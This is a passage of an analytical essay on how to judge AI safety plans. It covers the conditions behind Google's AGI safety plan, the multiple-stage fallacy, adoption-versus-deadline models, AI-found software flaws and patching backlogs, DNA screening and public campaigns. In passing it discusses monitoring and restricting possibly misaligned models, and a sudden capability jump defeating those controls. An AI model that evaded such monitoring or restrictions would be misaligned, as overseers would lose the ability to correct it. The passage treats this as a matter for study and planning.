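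Szilárd and his colleagues later found a better arrangement. As Grace describes it, journals checked results and recorded who had made each discovery first, but withheld the details. Physicists could then keep their results secret without losing the credit, which removed much of the sacrifice that the first scheme had required of every physicist.

Szilárd had mixed success with politicians too. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of nuclear weapons in 1939, and Roosevelt set up an advisory committee, but MIRI doubts that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. *Linkpost* (Langosco, 2022) reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on how Szilárd and other scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. The strong form of the report's thesis is that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them.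 Langosco is not fully convinced, but accepts that anyone who wants influence needs a good model of the institutions involved.

That weaker claim also suggests a sensible way to relax Wentworth's rule. A plan may include persuasion if somebody has evidence of how the people it must persuade respond to it. A pilot with twenty hospitals provides evidence about how hospitals respond, but little about whether a health minister will pay for the other two thousand.

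### Eight conditions for Google's plan

Other people's cooperation is rarely the only thing a plan needs. The forum post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* counts what would have to be true for Google's safety plan of April 2025 to succeed. The plan itself, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, covers AI systems as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Part of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The post lists eight conditions:

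1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. After a stronger ability appears, there is enough time to work out how to handle it.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal a dangerous ability if a model has one.
5. Google can align the AI that it uses to help with alignment, or can easily spot that it is misaligned, or can use it safely without aligning it.
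6. Google devotes enough computing power to alignment research, even when something else would be more profitable.
7. An AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's survival.
8. An AI that falls short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

A plan can be likely to fail even if each condition it depends on is likely to be true. If eight independent conditions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 80% each, it is 17%.

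The post calls such a plan "depth-first", because each step builds on the one before. It recommends "breadth-first" plans, which combine several actions that depend on different conditions, so one can work if another fails. If three independent actions each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78% (1 − 0.6³). Condition 5 already has some of this breadth, since any one of its three alternatives would satisfy it.

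Google's plan is a little broader than the list suggests. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence against a misaligned model. They would train the model not to pursue harmful goals, and they would monitor it and restrict its access to other systems so that it could do little damage if the training failed. However, they rely throughout on "approximate continuity", the assumption that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce sudden large jumps in general ability. A big enough jump could defeat both the training and the monitoring.

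In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Google should plan mostly for gradual progress, but objected that its only answer to a sudden jump was to raise the alarm. He argued that Google would need to decide beforehand who may raise the alarm and what happens next, because there would be little time and strong pressure to carry on.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions together can make almost any outcome look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination, compared with the 25% implied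 by Silver's figures for the last two stages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, attributes such mistakes to a few habits. People forget that the steps are correlated. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than Silver had thought, and so more likely to survive the fifth. The right probability for each step is therefore the one that would apply if all the earlier steps had already succeeded:

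P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Correlation between Google's eight conditions can greatly affect the chance that all of them are true. Suppose there is an even chance that Google turns out to be a careful and well-run developer, in which case each condition has a 98% chance of being true, and otherwise each has an 82% chance. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight are true is 53%, up from 43% if they were independent. Without knowing how the conditions are related, we can conclude only that the chance that all eight are true lies between 20% and 90%.

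Past success isn't always encouraging, though. As a comment on *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* points out, a team that noticed and fixed its first three problems only after they occurred is less likely to prevent the fourth than a team that prevented the first three.

People also overlook alternative routes, and so treat optional steps as necessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates. There is a similar mistake in the list of conditions for Google's plan, which includes AI solving alignment as a requirement. Shah and colleagues write that their approach is not mainly aimed at building an AI that does safety research, although it could be adapted for that. Conditions 6 and 8 are therefore less essential than they look. Condition 5 is harder to drop, because the plan does use AI to help supervise AI that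 is more capable than people.

Condition 1 is also too strict. Approximate continuity allows progress to be very fast in calendar time if it is gradual relative to the computing power and effort put into it. Allowing for fast progress makes condition 1 easier to meet but condition 2 harder, since there is less time to respond.

Another habit is to shade every estimate towards the middle. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a claim with a true probability of 90%, split into two dozen parts that must all be true. Someone who gives each part a cautious-sounding 95% and multiplies them gets 29%. Reaching 90% would require giving each part 99.6%, a figure that looks reckless. A critic who wants a low number can therefore get one by adding steps.

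The formula above is true, and some plans do need many things to go right, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that nobody should use the method. The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had used one of his estimates as a bad example. Businesses routinely predict how many people will become customers by estimating the share who get past each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. The method also helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to go more smoothly than such projects usually do.

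Those business estimates work well partly because companies have watched thousands of people go through each step. ControlAI has similar experience with its briefings. But nobody has watched an AI solve alignment, so an estimate for condition 8 is mostly judgement.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, shows how to use the method carefully when there are no such records. He divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The product was about 5%:

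65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Carlsmith treated this as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. With his lowest and highest plausible figures, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and a year later he had raised his own estimate to over 10%. He also restated the argument with fewer premises, to check that the result did not depend on the number of steps. But he warned that an argument with very few steps can hide how much has to be true. It makes sense to estimate a safety plan's chance of success using both many steps and few, and to look for the reason if the answers are far apart.

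*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which is to overestimate a breadth-first plan's chance of success. If someone lists ten independent routes to success and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If the true chance for each is 1%, the total is just under 10%. The routes are also unlikely to be independent. For example, they may all rely on the same company or on AI progress staying gradual.

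### Putting a number on a plan

A society-wide plan can get through all its early steps and still reach too few people before the deadline. One formula brings these considerations together:

V = P × E[B(A(T))]

V is the share of the risk that the plan is expected to remove. P is the chance that the earlier steps succeed, allowing adoption to start. T is the number of years from the start of adoption to the deadline. In the earlier formulas, T meant the time that adoption needs. A(T) is the share of people or organisations that have adopted by the deadline, and B is the share of the risk removed at that level of adoption. E is the average over all possible deadlines, weighted by their probability.

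The imaginary security practice from earlier starts with 1% of organisations, takes ten years to go from 10% to 90%, and eventually reaches everyone. Suppose a funder puts the chance of a deadline in three years at 30%, in five years at 30%, in ten years at 20% and in fifteen years at 20%. The last column shows a practice that spreads five times as fast.

| Deadline | Probability | Adoption by then, 10-year curve | Adoption by then, 2-year curve |
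|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 4% | 88% |
| 5 years | 30% | 8% | Over 99% |
| 10 years | 20% | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 15 years | 20% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Weighted average | | 30% | 96% |

If the benefit is proportional to adoption, and universal adoption would remove the whole risk, the slow practice removes 30% of the risk on average. If instead the practice does nothing below 60% adoption and removes the whole risk above it, it takes more than eleven years to produce any benefit. Only the fifteen-year deadline allows that, so the plan has a 20% chance of working.

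These figures assume that adoption definitely starts. If the earlier steps have a 50% chance of success, V is 15% in the proportional case and 10% in the threshold case.

On the 2-year curve, the practice removes 96% of the risk in the proportional case. Adoption passes 60% after about two years and three months, before any of the deadlines, so the threshold version always works. Speeding up adoption makes the proportional plan about three times as valuable and the threshold plan five times as valuable, while raising P from 50% to 100% would only double the value of either plan. Campaigners who spend nearly all their effort on getting a policy announced, and little on how people will take it up, may be trying to raise the wrong term.

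A head start also helps. If 10% of organisations had already adopted the slow practice, a level it would otherwise take five and a half years to reach, average adoption at the deadline would be 62% instead of 30%, and the threshold version would work 40% of the time.

The late deadlines matter most to the slow plan. Its adoption is 8% at the median deadline of five years, so a test at that deadline alone would make the threshold version seem never to work. In the proportional case, the ten- and fifteen-year deadlines supply 88% of the slow plan's value, although their combined probability is 40%.

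The formula can mislead if P and T are linked. For example, a parliament might pass a security law only after a frightening AI incident, and such incidents are more likely if AI is advancing quickly. The funder should then use the probability of each deadline given that the law has passed. If those probabilities were 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, average adoption on the slow curve would be 18%, not 30%.

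### Seven questions to ask about a plan

Few plans come with an adoption curve or a measured value of P, but even rough answers to the following questions can show which part of the formula is weakest. Scoring the answers and adding them up would be a mistake, because the formula multiplies its parts, so a plan that nobody will start is worth nothing however well it would spread.

1. Who must act? The answer should name people or organisations, and say what each has to do. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead AI companies and have all warned of the danger, could not arrange a mutual pause between them. They might refuse, or need the cooperation of China's leader, as Grace acknowledges, but at least somebody can ask them. "Society must become more resilient" names nobody to ask.

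2. Does acting pay them? This affects both how fast adoption rises and where it stops. If the benefit goes mostly to others, the plan should say what will make up the difference, such as a subsidy, a legal duty or an arrangement like the one that let physicists keep the credit for unpublished work.

3. What does partial adoption buy? A plan's backers should be able to say roughly how much risk it removes at 10%, 30% and 60% adoption. A target alone does not answer the question, since the contact-tracing app saved thousands of lives at half of its target.

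4. Can holdouts undo it? A hospital that refuses to install a security tool mainly endangers its own patients. A laboratory that publishes a dangerous result endangers everyone, however many others kept quiet. If 20 laboratories must all stay silent and each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, the secret survives with a probability of only 36%.

5. Is there a choke point? If one supplier can make the change for everyone, the planner has to ask whether acting pays the supplier, and what happens if the supplier later changes its mind.

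6. What early sign would show failure? The planners should choose it before they start, along with what they will do if they see it. After one year, adoption would be about 8% on the 2-year curve and 1.5% on the 10-year curve, so a survey could soon tell a fast plan from a slow one. It could not easily tell a 10-year curve from a 15-year one, which would differ by about half a percentage point even after two years. For slow plans it is better to watch an earlier step, such as whether a ministry has set aside any money by the agreed date.

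7. Does the plan help if the deadline is late? Slow plans usually do most of their good in that case, provided that the protection lasts. Better procedures for approving large payments would probably still be useful in fifteen years. Training people to hear the flaws in today's fake voices probably would not.

### The case for funding slow plans

A slow plan will often look worse than a fast one when judged alone. It may still deserve money, because the value of the next dollar depends on which other plans funders already support.

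Suppose $10 million would give the fast plan in the table a 50% chance of getting started, and a second $10 million would raise this only to 55%, because the best people are already working on it. In the proportional case, the first $10 million removes 48% of the risk on average, and the second removes about 5 percentage points more. If the second $10 million instead gave the slow plan a 50% chance of getting started, it would remove 15% of the risk that plan addresses, on average. If both plans address the same risk, they partly duplicate each other. The slow plan would still add between seven and eight percentage points, more than the fast plan would with the same money, if their early steps succeed or fail independently and each plan removes the same share of the risk left by the other as it would remove alone.

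Even if funders agree on the right forecast, each may back only the few projects that look best under it. If so, they will all choose projects that work within five years, and nobody will pay for those that need fifteen. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they expect no funding, so funders see few good ones to support.

The case for funding slow plans early is also stronger than their average value suggests. If the deadline is fifteen years away, the fast plan could start five years late and still reach nearly everyone, but the same delay would cut the slow plan's adoption at the deadline from 88% to 45%. A funder who waits to see whether timelines are long may therefore start slow plans too late.

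A portfolio also helps prepare for different political futures. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* gives as its best example a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four scenarios and how each might end well. Barnett and Scher favour building the ability to halt AI development and then using it. An agreement to halt might be possible while the great powers are talking to each other and impossible during a war. Hardened hospitals and waterworks would still be useful in wartime.

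Without limits, this argument could justify almost any plan, since even a hopeless one would work in some imaginable future. A slow plan still has to remove more risk per dollar than the next-best use of the money, with late deadlines weighted by their probability. In the example, deadlines of ten years or more had a 40% chance. If the funder instead gave them a 5% chance, split evenly between ten and fifteen years, and split the other 95% evenly between three and five years, average adoption on the slow curve would fall to about 9%. With a 50% chance of getting started, the slow plan would then remove between 4% and 5% of the risk it addresses, and the second $10 million would do about as much good in the fast plan as in the slow one.

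## Can defences spread through society before dangerous AI does?

Hardening hospitals and waterworks is part of a larger plan to build resilience, which is society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. This is the best developed of the society-wide plans for AI. Its backers expect dangerous AI abilities to reach criminals and hostile states sooner or later, and want as many targets as possible to be ready. The rival plan is nonproliferation, in which governments or developers keep most people from getting those abilities by restricting who can build, release or use the models.

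### Resilience against nonproliferation

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single choke point. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a restricted ability could suddenly reach everyone, and society would have no other defence ready. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and rivals can match the best models within months.

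To hold an ability back for longer, governments would have to impose increasingly severe rules. They would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and limit even online access. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. The government eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

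Resilience has precedents too. After worms began spreading across the early internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Nobody restricted access to computers. Automated programs have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

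The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that AI's effects on the economy have looked normal so far, but has doubts about AI that improves itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to improve itself by 2028. If new dangers can emerge in systems that nobody designed to be dangerous, defenders may not know what to prepare for. Kapoor and Narayanan take Thompson to support barring companies from selling products that are too dangerous, but find him vague about the restrictions.

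The US government briefly did something like this in June 2026. It banned access to Anthropic's Mythos model worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model because of both models' hacking abilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the government lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. A government can evidently impose restrictions at this choke point within days and lift them just as quickly.

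Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case that restrictions cannot last long. Their case that society can be resilient by the time the restrictions fail is weaker, and two of their own concessions weaken it further.

Resilience needs action from a wide set of organisations. Congress has to pass laws and find money, agencies have to share warnings, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices have to act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the federal government is good at this kind of work. They want it to improve, but improving it adds another slow step to the plan.

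The other concession is that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. A hospital that wants to use AI for defence must find a budget, train staff and satisfy regulators, whereas a criminal can start immediately. Slow adoption makes sudden job losses less likely, but it raises the risk from misuse because it delays defenders and not attackers.

Partial adoption of defences can also do little to reduce the number of attacks when attackers can choose their targets. Suppose a country has 6,000 hospitals, and criminal gangs have enough skilled people to attack 200 a year. If 90% of the hospitals protect themselves, 600 are still exposed, and the gangs can attack 200 of those instead. The number of attacks starts to fall only when adoption passes about 97%. If AI lets the gangs attack every hospital they can get into, the damage is greater, but each newly protected hospital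 means one fewer victim, so partial adoption helps the country as a whole more than it did before.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Cybersecurity is the best test of whether defenders can move in time. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations that maintain critical software. The project aimed to fix flaws before similar models became widely available, which makes it an attempt to use an adaptation buffer.

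A software flaw stays dangerous until everyone who runs the software has installed a correction, called a patch. Before they can do that, somebody has to find the flaw, somebody has to check that it is real and report it, and the maintainers have to write, test and release the patch.

AI has greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

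Checking has not kept up with discovery. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November the company's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed about 94% as real. The firms had confirmed some 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers after review, so the backlog included confirmed flaws as well as unchecked ones.

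The May figures in the table come from the Glasswing update and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported, with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

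Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new reports arrived. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a total of 421 patches nearly five months into the project, which means the pace stayed at roughly three a day.

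The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Anthropic may not know of every patch, and it sends some reports without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed list showed just 202 fixes when its headline total was 421. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic says publishing them early would help attackers.

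But maintainers still have to read a report to find out that it doesn't matter. Some have asked Anthropic to send them fewer. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the backlog has also forced schemes that pay for such reports to close, including the one run by cURL, a tool that many other programs use to transfer data.

AI can also draft the patches. At the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, the finalists' systems patched 43 planted flaws and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, but a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from getting a responsible person to understand and accept a change, and less from writing it. Companies that fix their own code avoid some of this delay because they don't have to persuade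 a volunteer to look at the flaw. Anthropic says business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though those flaws may have been easier to fix.

Companies need time to test patches, because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Todd Schell (2026), in *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast*, advises companies to try every patch on less important systems first. In November, Microsoft 365 failed for about 80% of its customers because of a mistake in a July update. The mistake appeared only under heavier use than Microsoft had tested. AI can run more tests, but they won't reveal a problem unless they include the conditions that cause it.

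Schell also reports that the number of published flaws in 2026 is already 114% higher than in all of 2025, while the number of patches in the catalogue of his employer, Ivanti, is up only 22%. One patch can fix dozens of flaws, so the work of installing patches may be growing much more slowly than the number of flaws.

### Why patches reach hospitals late

Organisations were already falling behind on installing patches before Mythos. The telecoms company Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which covers 2025, looks at how quickly they patch flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited by attackers. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch one, up from 32 the year before, and the median organisation had 16 to deal with, up from 11 (IT Brew, *By the numbers*). They completely fixed only 26% of critical flaws, down from 38% (Insurance Journal, *Verizon DBIR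 Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough*, 2026). The report's patching figures draw on more than a billion records, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* by Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied them.

Multiplying the number of flaws by the share fixed gives about four fixes for a typical organisation in both years. This is a rough estimate because it combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that organisations can fix a fairly constant number of flaws, however many there are. If so, finding more flaws does not make them safer unless somebody helps them choose which ones to fix.

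Finding and patching more flaws may even make organisations less safe if they are slow to install the patches. Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then exploit it where the patch hasn't been installed. Verizon says AI has helped attackers cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

In May 2017, a worm called WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's public hospitals and ambulances. Staff cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier, which would have protected most of the infected machines.

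Verizon's figures cover all sectors together, and hospitals and utilities are probably slower than average. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls them "trailing-edge organisations". They run old systems that are hard to switch off for maintenance, and they can't pay as much as banks for security staff. Many got by with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but that will no longer protect them if AI makes attacks cheap. Security companies have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers.

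Rules also cover these organisations unevenly. In November, attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave products although patches existed. CISA gave federal agencies until the 24th to install the patches, according to The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026). Such orders do not bind a private hospital or a town waterworks.

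Anthropic has widened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. The project can protect many of them indirectly, because a supplier can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but each customer is protected only after installing the new version.

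Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to spread defences the way they spread COVID-19 vaccines, which they had to develop, produce and distribute while lockdowns slowed the virus. Officials would decide which defenders need help first, pay to turn AI models into tools that work in places like hospitals, and send engineers to install them. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals' systems. That is about $6,500 for each of the country's roughly 6,100 hospitals, which may be enough to develop the tools but not to pay people to run them.

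Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest working through cloud companies and firms that manage security for many clients, since one improvement by such a company reaches all its customers. This is probably the fastest route, but it would not reach organisations that run their own old equipment, which often need the most help.

### Biological defences

AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but that person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore favour defences at these later steps, which work whether or not the attacker used AI. Some of these defences require many more people to act than others.

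Screening synthetic DNA requires few organisations to change their behaviour. Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check each order for dangerous sequences and each customer for a legitimate purpose. Members of an industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have agreed to do this, and the consortium estimates that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The screening software can also be updated centrally. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that the software would miss them, then worked with its makers on a fix. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

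An attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen, so the last 20% of capacity matters more than its size suggests. A law requiring a few dozen companies to screen could close much of that gap, though not in countries that refuse to pass one.

Protective equipment is harder to spread. A government can buy masks in a single decision, but it has to buy them early and in huge numbers. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a severe pandemic. The masks also have to arrive in time, fit properly and stay on through a working day.

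Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that companies such as Mozilla may have needed only a few weeks' notice to respond to Mythos. Vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting new pathogens take far longer to prepare, so governments need to start before a dangerous model appears. This work would also help against natural pandemics, so governments can justify it without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous.

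### Evidence that resilience measures work

There is little evidence on how well these measures work against AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to a cyberattack, for example, are fairly mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is not. The report's examples, which include DNA screening, offline backups and media literacy classes, come from dealing with threats that did not involve AI. Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan one of its advisers, so hostility towards resilience cannot explain the finding.

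The lack of evidence doesn't show that the measures fail. An offline backup can restore a hospital's records whether a person or an AI deleted them. Teaching people to spot fake videos is much less certain to help once the fakes improve. Funding is therefore safer when spent on measures that work regardless of how the attack was made.

Resilience is also underfunded, as measures that mostly benefit people other than the funder tend to be. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience to AI is only one of several causes that money will support. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

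Bengio and colleagues add that defensive research can help attackers. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, works for anyone who has it. They cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This is a reason to put installing software patches and stockpiling supplies such as masks ahead of building better discovery tools, since patches and stockpiles don't help attackers.

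### Can AI speed up adoption itself?

All of this assumes that organisations will keep adopting new things at roughly their old pace, but AI might change that pace. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes the related argument that people who worry about AI should speed up particular uses of it, including tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiating and verifying treaties. Wiser and better-coordinated institutions could then handle the remaining dangers, including ones nobody has yet thought of, which would partly answer Thompson's worry about unexpected abilities.

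Their main practical argument is that people can often do this unilaterally. Delaying a dangerous technology may require competitors to agree, but anyone can collect the data for a better forecasting system or build an interface that officials like using. They also argue that a small speed-up can matter a great deal if it means a protective ability arrives before the danger it protects against.

How often that will happen depends on the timing. Let D be the date of the danger, G the date on which the tool would have been ready anyway, and s the length of the speed-up. The speed-up reverses the order only if

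G − s < D < G

If D is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ten-year period that includes this interval, a six-month speed-up has a 5% chance of reversing the order, or 25% if the period is two years. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to advance very quickly and are fairly sure when that will happen.

For a tool that has to be widely used, G is the date when enough people use it, not the date when it first works. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognise this, and recommend building trusted brands and preparing key institutions, among other things. They expect to gain only weeks or months on products that companies already want to sell, but perhaps years on neglected ones. They also warn that coordination tools could help a small group seize power.

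Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argues that adoption is slow because people need time to change their routines and learn what can go wrong, even when a company can release a product to everyone overnight. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around it.

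Caution slows adoption too, often for good reason. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A ministry that adopted an AI forecasting system without a long trial could make a similar mistake with far more at stake.

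In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cited an estimate that Americans used generative AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of their working hours in August 2024. The Harvard tracker's latest figure is 5.3%. That share has grown by at least half in two years, which is quick for a technology that changes how people work, but about 95% of working hours still do not involve generative AI.

Figures for tools that improve public reasoning are scarcer. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests from users of the social network X to two AI chatbots between February and September 2025. That is roughly 8,000 a day on a network with hundreds of millions of users. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year. People seem to ask AI about the world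 mostly through general chatbots rather than special tools for better reasoning. If so, making the popular chatbots more accurate may be the quickest way to improve what millions of people read, and a few companies would decide whether to do it.

Tools for negotiation have done well in experiments. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that British volunteers discussing divisive subjects preferred group statements drafted by an AI to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. A dozen negotiators working on an AI treaty could benefit from such a tool even if nobody else used it. This part of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's plan therefore needs very few users, unlike their proposals for better public fact-checking.

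AI could also do some of the work of adopting defences. An AI agent could list a hospital's computers, test a patch on copies of them overnight and draft the paperwork for the regulator. The hospital would still need a spare scanner while the old one was out of service, and someone to take responsibility if something went wrong. Managers may give such agents more authority as they prove reliable, but an agent able to reorganise a hospital's computer systems with little supervision would also have many of the capabilities needed to attack them. The hospitals that most need this help would have to trust the agents early, during the few months when defenders have the best models and most attackers do not.

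## What can a mass public movement achieve in a few years?

A campaign to make governments restrict AI requires less of most people than a plan to spread defences. For the campaign to work, public concern has to become salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote. Salience then has to put pressure on politicians to pass a law that changes what AI developers do. The number of people who must act depends on what the movement wants them to do.

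### Votes, protests and boycotts

Voting takes little effort, and a few votes can matter. If 0.5% of voters switch sides because of AI, the margin moves by one percentage point, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. A petition can matter with even fewer people if the right ones sign it. ControlAI's British campaign has 125 signatures, all from parliamentarians.

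Sustained protest needs people to keep giving up their weekends. The AI newsletter Transformer put attendance at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Holly Elmore runs the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes her as saying that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Some activists have turned to tactics that need very few people, such as Michaël Trazzi's week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025.

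A boycott requires the most of people, because they have to change what they do every day. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents made up about three-quarters of bus passengers. Nearly all of them stayed off the buses for 381 days from December 1955, but ending segregated seating still took a Supreme Court ruling.

AI companies could easily replace the customers they lost to a small boycott. If one in twenty American users gave up generative AI, the share of adults using it would fall by about three percentage points. At the average rate of growth since 2024, new users would make up the loss in four months.

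People who boycott one AI company can move to another. At the end of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military's classified networks, campaigners urged people to quit ChatGPT. The data firm Sensor Tower found that Americans were deleting the app at about four times the previous day's rate. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude jumped at the same time. A boycott like this gives companies a reason to behave better than their rivals, but it does little to slow AI down.

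Bad publicity often does more than lost sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, and found that roughly a quarter of those that drew national press coverage won some concession, mostly because companies feared for their reputations. AI developers may be more sensitive to what investors think than to what subscribers do. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

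### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners often claim that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who had worked with Maria Stephan to compare 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. None of the campaigns failed if at least 3.5% of the population was actively taking part at the peak.

In 2020 Chenoweth reported that two movements, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, had passed 3.5% and still failed. Chenoweth called the figure a rule of thumb and pointed out that most successful movements never reached it.

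The figure may not apply to AI at all because, like the 25% tipping point in the naming experiments, it comes from one kind of setting. The campaigns in the data aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Crowds often win such struggles by persuading soldiers and officials to stop obeying orders. A law on AI needs legislators' votes, and a march influences legislators mainly by suggesting how the rest of the public will vote in elections.

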